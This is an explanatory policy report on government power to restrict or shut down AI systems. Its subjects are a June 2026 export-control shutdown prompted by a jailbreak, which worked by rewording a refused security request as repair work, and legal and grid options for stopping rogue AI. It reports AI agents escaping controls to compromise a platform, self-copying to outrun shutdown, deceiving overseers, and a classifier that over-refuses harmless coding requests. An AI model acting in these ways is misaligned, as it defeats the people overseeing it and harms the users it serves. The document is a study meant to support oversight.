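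The cryptography request avoided some of the trouble that came with the orders. Officials didn't have to find a law that fitted, nobody sued, and work could start while officials were still unsure how serious the danger was. But the companies weren't entirely free to refuse. HSF Kramer, writing about the government's voluntary reviews of new models, says the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out. By October, Anthropic had already been subject to the military ban and the June order.

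The laboratories also had fairly little to lose by agreeing to the request, because cryptography research brings them little income and pausing it doesn't interrupt service to their customers. Their agreement is weak evidence that a company would withdraw its best-selling model or abandon an expensive training run, especially if it thought the government had misjudged the danger.

The NSA may not want to rely on cooperation for long. Reuters reported that the agency had drafted rules and shown them to the companies. The rules could require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and let the agency see any significant code-breaking result first. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. The government's last attempt to impose strict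 controls on encryption, in the 1990s, failed.

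## What happened when Washington restricted two frontier AI models in June 2026?

Almost six months before the cryptography request became public, the government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two frontier models, and the company switched them off for everyone. This is the closest recorded event to an emergency shutdown of an AI system.

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are the same model with different safeguards. It is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code that exploits them, which helps people both defend and attack computer systems. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block anything that looks like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing,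 to find software flaws before attackers did.

- **9 June 2026:** Anthropic releases both models.
- **11 June:** Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a way past Fable 5's safeguards.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them worldwide.
- **26 June:** The department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again.
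- **30 June:** It withdraws the controls.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returns worldwide.

### Three days from release to shutdown

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers tried to get past the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company said the US government had approved the release, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

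Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

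Senior officials met the next morning, a Friday. Around noon they asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes, according to a person close to the company. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes three calls that afternoon. Officials had shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". They urged Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily. He argued that the jailbreak was too narrow to matter much, asked for more time and information, and made no promise. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

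The two sides disagree about how much choice the company had. A senior White House official said the government used export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. The person close to Anthropic said nobody had begged or even asked, and that the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down without giving details of the threat. Herrera and Nolan place that deadline before the formal order. Even on the government's account, Anthropic had only about four hours between Amodei's first call and the order.

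The order arrived at 5:21 pm in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an "is informed" letter, the same kind that had stopped Nvidia's H20 sales. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 pm.

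The shutdown took less than five hours, whereas the Pentagon needed seven months to remove Claude from its own systems. The company complied even though it thought the order was wrong and had just declined officials' request to withdraw the model. This is a point in favour of having the legal power to issue such orders.

However, this was about as easy a case as a government could face. Anthropic controlled access to the models and intended to obey the law. Fable 5 was three days old, so few customers could have built much that depended on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available.

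### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted. Most of the known details come from Anthropic, which had recently filed to go public and had a great deal to lose, and much of the rest comes from anonymous officials.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote on X the day after the order that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails separating the consumer model from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Three people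 familiar with the government's thinking told Cai and Haslett that other companies had also raised concerns, and one said the main problem was that Anthropic didn't take the matter seriously.

Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. In its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But when Anthropic ran the same tests on weaker models, several found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models.

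Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and describes it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used software with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to look for security problems but complied when they rephrased the request as ordinary repair work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work, not a bypass.

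That last claim goes too far. Fable refused a request and then did much the same task when the researchers reworded it, so a safeguard had failed. Anthropic itself later listed exploit writing among the high-risk activities that Fable's classifiers should block. But the failure seems to have given attackers very little they couldn't already get elsewhere.

Much of the argument arose because officials were asking whether the barrier between the public and Mythos had broken, while Anthropic was asking whether the break let anyone do something new and dangerous. The public evidence favours Anthropic on the second question, although the NSA may have seen something it hasn't disclosed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), still called the severity of the break "contested" two weeks after the order.

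It was predictable that someone would find a jailbreak of some kind. According to CNAS, Fable's published documentation reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had jailbroken the model within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer tasks. Anthropic had also said at launch that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If any jailbreak was grounds for withdrawal, the government had reason to object before 9 June.

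The officials' decision looks more reasonable given what they had heard by that Friday. Since April, Anthropic had been saying that this class of model was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. One of its biggest investors was now reporting a way around those safeguards, and Amodei wouldn't take the model down. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that when a company keeps calling its product a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". A mistaken shutdown could also be reversed, unlike an attack on a bank or a power grid.

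### The suspicion about China

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

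Herrera and Nolan also cite background reporting from the Washington Post. Weeks earlier, the administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations to receive Mythos. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. But the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

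This second concern fits the letter better than the jailbreak does. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get hold of the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. That concern would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had most of the abilities that a jailbreak of Fable was supposed to unlock.

If the real concern was China, Amodei spent Friday afternoon addressing the wrong one. Anthropic could have offered to remove particular organisations from the Mythos list, a much smaller step than a worldwide shutdown.

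Some people suspected that officials had acted out of spite, since the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that denial harder to believe by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. None of this proves the suspicion, but officials could have answered it more easily if they had published an explanation.

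### Is using a model an export?

On 12 June, the government used export law to require Anthropic to have a licence, because it had no law designed for withdrawing a dangerous AI model. Trump's executive order on AI security, issued on 2 June, had set up only a voluntary review of new models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

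Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers that Lutnick's letter relied on. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. The second lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. That rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to citizens of every foreign country, including Britain and Canada.

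Export law also has a "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Because of this rule, the order applied to foreign nationals living in America.

The harder question is what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possible answers.

The **weights** fit the law best, because they are technology that someone could send abroad. But people who use Claude over the internet never receive the weights, which stay on the servers that run the model. A control on weights would therefore affect hardly anyone except Anthropic's foreign staff.

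The model's outputs might count as controlled technology in some cases. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. If Fable wrote instructions for making such a tool, sending them abroad could be an export. To ban all foreign users on this basis, the government would have to argue that the model's safeguards couldn't reliably block such answers, a point the two sides disputed.

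Under the broadest reading, which Lutnick seems to adopt in his letter, any remote access is an export. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department took the opposite position on cloud software in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that all three were still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which it would hardly have needed to do if the department already had that power.

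Legal experts disagreed about the order. Rozenshtein called it "facially plausible" in an interview for Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also violate the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The remote access argument looks like the weakest part of the government's case, given the government's own earlier opinions.

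Anthropic negotiated over the order instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, before the courts could settle the question. Officials could therefore try the same argument again.

The choice of law also produced an order that didn't match the danger, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order in full and left Fable running for every American, with the supposed flaw unfixed. The order stopped the jailbreak only because Anthropic couldn't make that check and so had to cut off Americans too.

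Anthropic may be able to identify foreign users next time. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Its business customers would have more trouble. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that foreign employees and contractors can reach a model indirectly, through a sales tool or an automated program that sends it requests. A company would have to find all of those connections before it could say who was using the model.

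### Who lost access

The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that it might deny access to some of the researchers the company needed to fix the model. Lutnick exempted the foreign employees for Mythos 5 on 26 June, two weeks into the talks. An order that let named staff keep working on a repair would have avoided the problem from the start.

Customers had no warning. According to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*, developers found automated work frozen partway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. The switch to Chinese models was an awkward result because the measure was meant to protect America from China.

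Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software for lawyers and has some Canadian developers who work in Canada. It told the court that the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). As a plaintiff, Legion had reason to describe the harm in strong terms, and it had used Fable for at most three days. Losing the model might have set the company back against its competitors, but it's hard to see how that could threaten its existence while the older models still worked.

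The loss of Mythos 5 probably mattered more. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised it, told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

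The NSA was also using Mythos 5 and was affected by the order, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The agency had reportedly pushed for export controls itself.

Nobody has shown that an attacker succeeded because defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and such a link would be hard to trace. Moussouris and others argued that attackers could carry on with other tools, including foreign models outside US jurisdiction. They were probably right about this jailbreak, given how many models passed Anthropic's tests. The argument wouldn't hold for a model with a capability that no other model had.

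Allied governments were in a weaker position than American companies because they had no say in the outcome. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating the models. A group of US institutions got Mythos 5 back first, so foreign partners had to wait longer. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning against relying too much on American technology, according to The State of AI.

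On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to partners the government had approved. According to the law firm Steptoe, about 20 organisations got access to the most powerful version. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

### The terms of return

Lutnick's letter did not say what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. Senior technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked. According to Herrera and Nolan, press accounts said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which security experts considered impossible.

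On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same capability, what criteria it would use to lift the controls and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice steps that the 2018 law requires before the government controls an emerging technology. Officials should have been able to answer most of these questions before sending the department's letter.

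In late June, Axios reported that other agencies had cleared Fable but that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree. This gave a say to the Pentagon, which Anthropic was fighting in court.

Wingrove and Metz reported that friction eased after Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, took over the talks with Lutnick and other officials while Amodei stayed in the background. In a letter to Brown on 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and restored access to Mythos 5 first, for named institutions and their foreign employees. This order made sense even though Mythos had fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it.

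As part of the settlement of 30 June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. It also made promises about future models, including earlier government access for testing, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Steptoe, Anthropic also agreed to coordinate future launches with the government.

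The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Fable then passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the size of the increase. Steptoe's columnist, a lawyer who had already had trouble getting Fable to answer bland questions about drug patents, found it "even touchier than before", although that is one person's impression. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse at defensive work, and wrote in July that defenders were still being slowed down.

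It is also unclear how much the fix improved safety. The classifier targets one technique, which Anthropic said gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the department could have found out by asking these researchers before it sent the letter.

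The government may have valued the promises of early access and faster reporting more than the classifier, since they could help with a future model that really is dangerous. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it wasn't immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials to lift the controls. So another developer that receives such a letter will have little idea what would satisfy them.

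### Measuring a jailbreak

After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The early version has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise the level if it seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

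CNAS proposed a similar test of its own. The two overlap on three questions.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what it unlocks, compared with what attackers already have? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can other people obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | Not scored separately |
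| Does it still work in long conversations and automated tasks? | Not scored separately | Depth |

In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. The company illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw that December, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

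If Anthropic's tests on weaker models were right, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have scored zero too. That should make readers a little suspicious, since the company wrote the scale just after making that argument in its own defence. The principle is still sensible, because withdrawing one model does little good if attackers can get the same help from another. But the standard falls as the industry advances. If several public models could help someone attack a power grid, a jailbreak that made one more model do so would add little and score low, even though the overall danger had become severe.

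CNAS would have the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other models and judge how serious it is. The government would then choose a proportionate response, ranging from a simple patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public access. This would be better than letting developers assess their own failures. It could also be fast enough for an emergency, at least for a jailbreak as simple as Amazon's. By the night of 12 June, Anthropic had checked the reported technique against other companies' models, and government testers with the same report could have done so before Lutnick signed the letter.

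## Could the government stop an AI system if its developer could not or would not?

The June 2026 order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran its models on servers it controlled and chose to obey. A government might instead face a developer that refuses to obey or has lost control of its system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that if an AI system escaped control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough.

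The paper focuses on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. If civilisation were at stake, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The resulting agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own) breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments. The original developer has no control over the adapted version, and the firm doesn't realise anything is wrong.

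### Six steps of escalation

Colgan and colleagues describe six increasingly drastic responses. Each one depends on different people.

| Step | Who must act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | The developer, or the company using the model | Nobody notices the problem |
| 2. Disconnect the system and cancel its accounts | The developer or cloud company | The system has access that nobody knows about |
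| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force others to cut the site's internet connections | Network companies and the operator of a shared data centre | Officials must reach many companies, using laws that suit the task badly or that nobody has tested |
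| 6. Cut off grid power | The utility, grid operator and government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

AI companies carry out most of the first three steps, and some are trying to speed them up. In one incident, AI agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since overhauled its response system and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Such procedures would save time when OpenAI wanted to stop a system on its own machines, but they wouldn't help officials if OpenAI disagreed with them or if the system was running somewhere else.

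The later steps matter only if the earlier ones fail, which Colgan and colleagues think could happen in four ways. The developer might be unwilling to act, the developer might be unable to act, the system might have compromised the tools for monitoring and stopping it, or people might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. They point out that a capable system could cause several of these failures at once, for instance by deceiving the people responsible for shutting it down. This is a good reason not to treat the steps as independent safeguards. It applies much less when a company only refuses to act, since its refusal wouldn't stop a data centre operator from acting.

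Shutting down the data centre looks like the most promising step against an unwilling developer. The operator's on-site staff can turn off both the grid supply and the backup generators without understanding the model. If the operator refuses, a court can order it to act. Colgan and colleagues also think the courts are the realistic route, and they call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". But some large developers run their own data centres, so the unwilling developer may also be the operator.

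### Finding the right machines

The paper identifies five ways a power cut-off could fail. Officials may struggle to locate the hardware, and so not know which data centre to shut down. The five also include on-site backup power, as well as legal and institutional uncertainties.

A training run is the easiest target to find, because it needs so much compute that only a few huge sites can host one. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database describes Colossus, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its Grok models, as a hangar bigger than a dozen football fields. At full capacity, it would use as much electricity in a year as 200,000 American homes. Stopping a training run also does little immediate harm to the public, because nobody depends on an unfinished model. But officials might have to decide before the run ends. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse,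 2025) warns that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before its training is complete.

A finished model is harder to locate than one in training. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, less visible and more numerous. The operator of a shared data centre would know who was renting the machines but might not know what software they were running. Shutting down the whole data centre would cut off every other tenant.

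Shutting down a model won't stop copies run by other people who already have its weights. When a developer releases the weights openly, anyone can download them, and no single company can withdraw them. An agent that can move to other computers faster than officials can find it and issue an order would be even harder to stop. Colgan and colleagues exclude this case from most of their analysis, but they say that some agents already seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and that trying to shut them down is unlikely to work.

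Once a hostile AI had spread around the world, a government's remaining options would be extreme. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three: shutting down the global internet, setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, and deploying specialised AI systems against the hostile one. Either of the first two would do enormous harm, for instance by cutting off hospitals and payment systems. This is one of the best arguments for acting fast, since an order given before the AI spreads might need to cover only one building.

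### What happens when a data centre loses the grid

Large data centres usually have batteries and generators so a power failure doesn't interrupt service to their customers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this equipment kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, has had at least three such events since 2024.

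The biggest came on 22 July 2026, when a transmission line failed and protective equipment at many data centres responded by switching them to backup power at about the same time. Voltage and frequency fluctuated on the grid from Washington to Chicago and returned to normal after about ten minutes, according to TechNews' *全球最大資料中心聚落出狀況！3 GW 用電瞬間消失，美國電網一度失衡* (2026), a Taiwanese account of a Reuters report. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reported that the data centres had been drawing 3.8 gigawatts. That is nearly twice what Colossus and two other xAI sites nearby are expected to need in total. The event was the largest of its kind in the history of PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and Washington.

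*3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) compares it with a 2024 event that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid standards, investigated. About 70 facilities dropped off the grid in July 2024, and about 40 switched to backup generators in February 2025, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Line faults triggered both events.

These events were imperfect tests of a forced shutdown, because nobody was trying to turn the data centres off and the grid soon recovered. They suggest that backup power starts reliably, but they don't show how long it would last if a utility refused to reconnect a site. Generators eventually need more fuel, and police could turn away the delivery trucks. But if police controlled the entrance, it would be much quicker to send someone in to turn off the generators.

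Cutting off grid power would not shut down a site that can run without it. DiGangi (2026) reports in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* on an xAI data centre with its own gas plant. The Defense Department called the site critical to national security and revealed that the military had used Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. Officials who wanted to close the site in an emergency might therefore have to overcome objections from the Defense Department as well as xAI.

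A sudden disconnection can also endanger the grid, because power stations are still producing electricity that the data centres have stopped using. In November 2026 NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to federal energy regulators for new reliability requirements (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM had been considering "ride-through" standards, which require data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances. These standards needn't stop a utility from deliberately disconnecting a site. Since the grid survived the loss of 3.8 gigawatts without warning, it could probably cope with losing one very large data centre, especially if PJM had a few minutes' notice. Cutting off every data centre in Northern Virginia would be much riskier.

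Other policy proposals would make data centres harder to turn off. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for the government to designate data centres as critical infrastructure and emphasises the need for spare capacity to keep computing going during a disruption. This is sensible protection against an attack or a storm, but a data centre that can survive those can also survive an attempt to shut it down from outside.

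### Emergency powers over the grid

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act already gives the Energy Secretary a fast emergency power over electricity. The secretary can order "almost any change" to how the electricity system operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. The Energy Department used this power in response to 39 events between 2000 and 1 October 2026, 23 of which involved weather.

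The US government can act within a day or so. On 11 October 2026, the grid operator PJM asked the Department of Energy for an emergency order because it expected high demand while many power stations were closed for maintenance. The department announced the order the next day, effective from 13 to 16 October (*Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions*, 2026). The order allowed PJM to direct backup generators to run as a last resort. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) explained that PJM could therefore move large customers such as data centres onto backup power.

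The order let PJM supply data centres with less grid power while their own generators kept them running, so its purpose was nearly the opposite of turning them off. E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* describes a similar order from May, in which "curtailing" data centres meant having them rely on their own generators. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06*, issued before a winter storm in January, treats backup generation at data centres and other large sites as a largely untapped source of electricity.

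The secretary could arguably use the same law to shut down a data centre. The law covers emergencies with "other causes" as well as power shortages. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), from June, instructs the backup generators as well as PJM to comply, so the department already claims authority over customers' equipment. Grid operators also know how to disconnect customers, because they do it in the worst shortages to prevent a wider blackout.

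The case against is stronger. The law authorises orders about connecting facilities and generating, delivering and transmitting electricity, but it does not mention cutting off a customer because of what its computers are doing. The Congressional Research Service describes no order since 2000 that did this. Recent orders also rest on a finding about the electricity supply. In the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), for example, the secretary cites a sudden increase in demand and shortages of electricity and generating capacity.

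In September 2026 a federal appeals court interpreted the power more narrowly when it struck down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open. It ruled that the law requires "a grid-reliability risk" that calls for an immediate response from the department. The secretary could plausibly claim such a risk if a rogue AI system were attacking power stations, but that argument would probably fail if the system were extorting money from hospitals.

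### Other legal powers

The **Defense Production Act** helps the government obtain what it needs for national defence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had considered using it to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, which is very different from making a company stop. But Hastings-Woodhouse describes how it could be used indirectly against training runs. The president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. If the government used these powers to claim most of the country's AI compute, there might be too little left for anyone else to train a frontier model. Experts dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. It would also be a clumsy way to stop one small system already running.

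The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president freeze property and block transactions after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, and the property must involve a foreign interest. The law could therefore help if a foreign group rented American servers to run a dangerous model, but it is poorly suited to a case where an American firm loses control of its own system inside the United States.

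The government can impose export controls quickly, as the June order showed, but they govern who may receive a technology, not whether a machine may run. They also rely on the threat of penalties, which might persuade a company that wants to stay in business but wouldn't affect an AI system that had escaped the company's control.

The government's remaining option is to go to court. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) notes that authorities might eventually get a court order to disconnect a data centre, but that a rogue agent might use the delay to copy itself. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks, without first hearing from the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The government's lawyers would probably need longer than the judge, because they would have to identify the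 right data centre, gather convincing evidence and find a law that supported their request.

In the paper's example, the lawyers would have an obvious starting point in the break-ins, but they would still have to work out how computer crime laws apply when no person told the software to break in. A developer that insisted on training a model that officials merely feared would be harder to stop, because it might not be breaking any law.

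Colgan and colleagues seem right about electricity. Shutdowns in general look somewhat more feasible, because a data centre operator who agreed with officials could turn off the machines without waiting for an order, though the operator's lawyers might still want one in case the customer sued. New legislation could settle some of this, but the paper finds that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. Representative Ted Lieu's proposed kill switch, for example, would rely on the AI company to disable its own system, according to the German broadcaster DW.

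### What a response plan would contain

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends how governments and developers should prepare to detect a loss of control, escalate the response and contain the system.

For **detection**, Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on what loss of control means and what would count as evidence of it. The term already appears in a California law and a European code of practice, but Apollo Research says policymakers still lack a shared understanding they can act on. Somani and colleagues also recommend better tests for warning signs. Developers do most of the testing and monitoring, few outsiders check the results, and a model may behave differently in a test. Governments should also help track compute,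 which would make it easier to find the right data centre.

The biggest gap in **escalation** is that nobody has set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually. At level 5 of its severity scale, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. Officials who wait for unmistakable proof may not get it until level 5, while officials who act at a much lower level will sometimes shut down a harmless system. An agreed threshold wouldn't remove this dilemma, but people could debate it before an emergency instead of during a few phone calls, as happened in June 2026.

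Somani and colleagues also recommend escalation protocols, regular exercises, whistleblower protections and possibly mandatory incident reporting. Hastings-Woodhouse designs a reporting system in more detail for a hypothetical government AI project. Staff would report a worrying capability well before it reached the level that required a pause. Urgent warnings could travel through something like CRITIC, an alert system that US intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

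The recommendations on **containment** are less specific. They call for developers to prepare "rapid and flexible" measures and help advance containment research, and for governments to strengthen the protection of model weights. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. Gruetzemacher (2026) says that very little work addresses what to do once a system is outside human control, and proposes planning for containment and for infrastructure that can withstand the damage.

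Participants in RAND exercises about a fictional robot insurgency also wanted a detailed response plan written before the crisis, according to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Their other priorities were more resilient infrastructure and rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. That doesn't mean Chinese officials know how to shut down a data centre safely.

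An American plan for the later steps on the Brown University list could start with routine preparations. Officials could keep a list of large data centres and, for each one, the name of someone who can turn off both the grid supply and the backup power at any hour. Government lawyers could draft the court papers in advance, with blanks for the address and the evidence. PJM and other grid operators could decide how much warning they need before a large site disconnects. Data centre operators could identify the tenants whose services people's lives depend on, so that those tenants have somewhere else to run them.

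## When has government moved this fast and done it well?

Preparations like these take time and money, and are worth making only if they help officials who have hours to act instead of months. We can't tell from the 2025 cuts whether they do, because so many of those cuts were fast and unprepared. Two earlier government actions were faster, but the people who carried them out had practised much of the work, and both actions largely succeeded. In March 2023 regulators closed a large bank on a Friday and reopened it on the Monday. On 11 September 2001 air traffic controllers got about 4,500 aircraft on the ground within hours.

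### Closing a bank over a weekend

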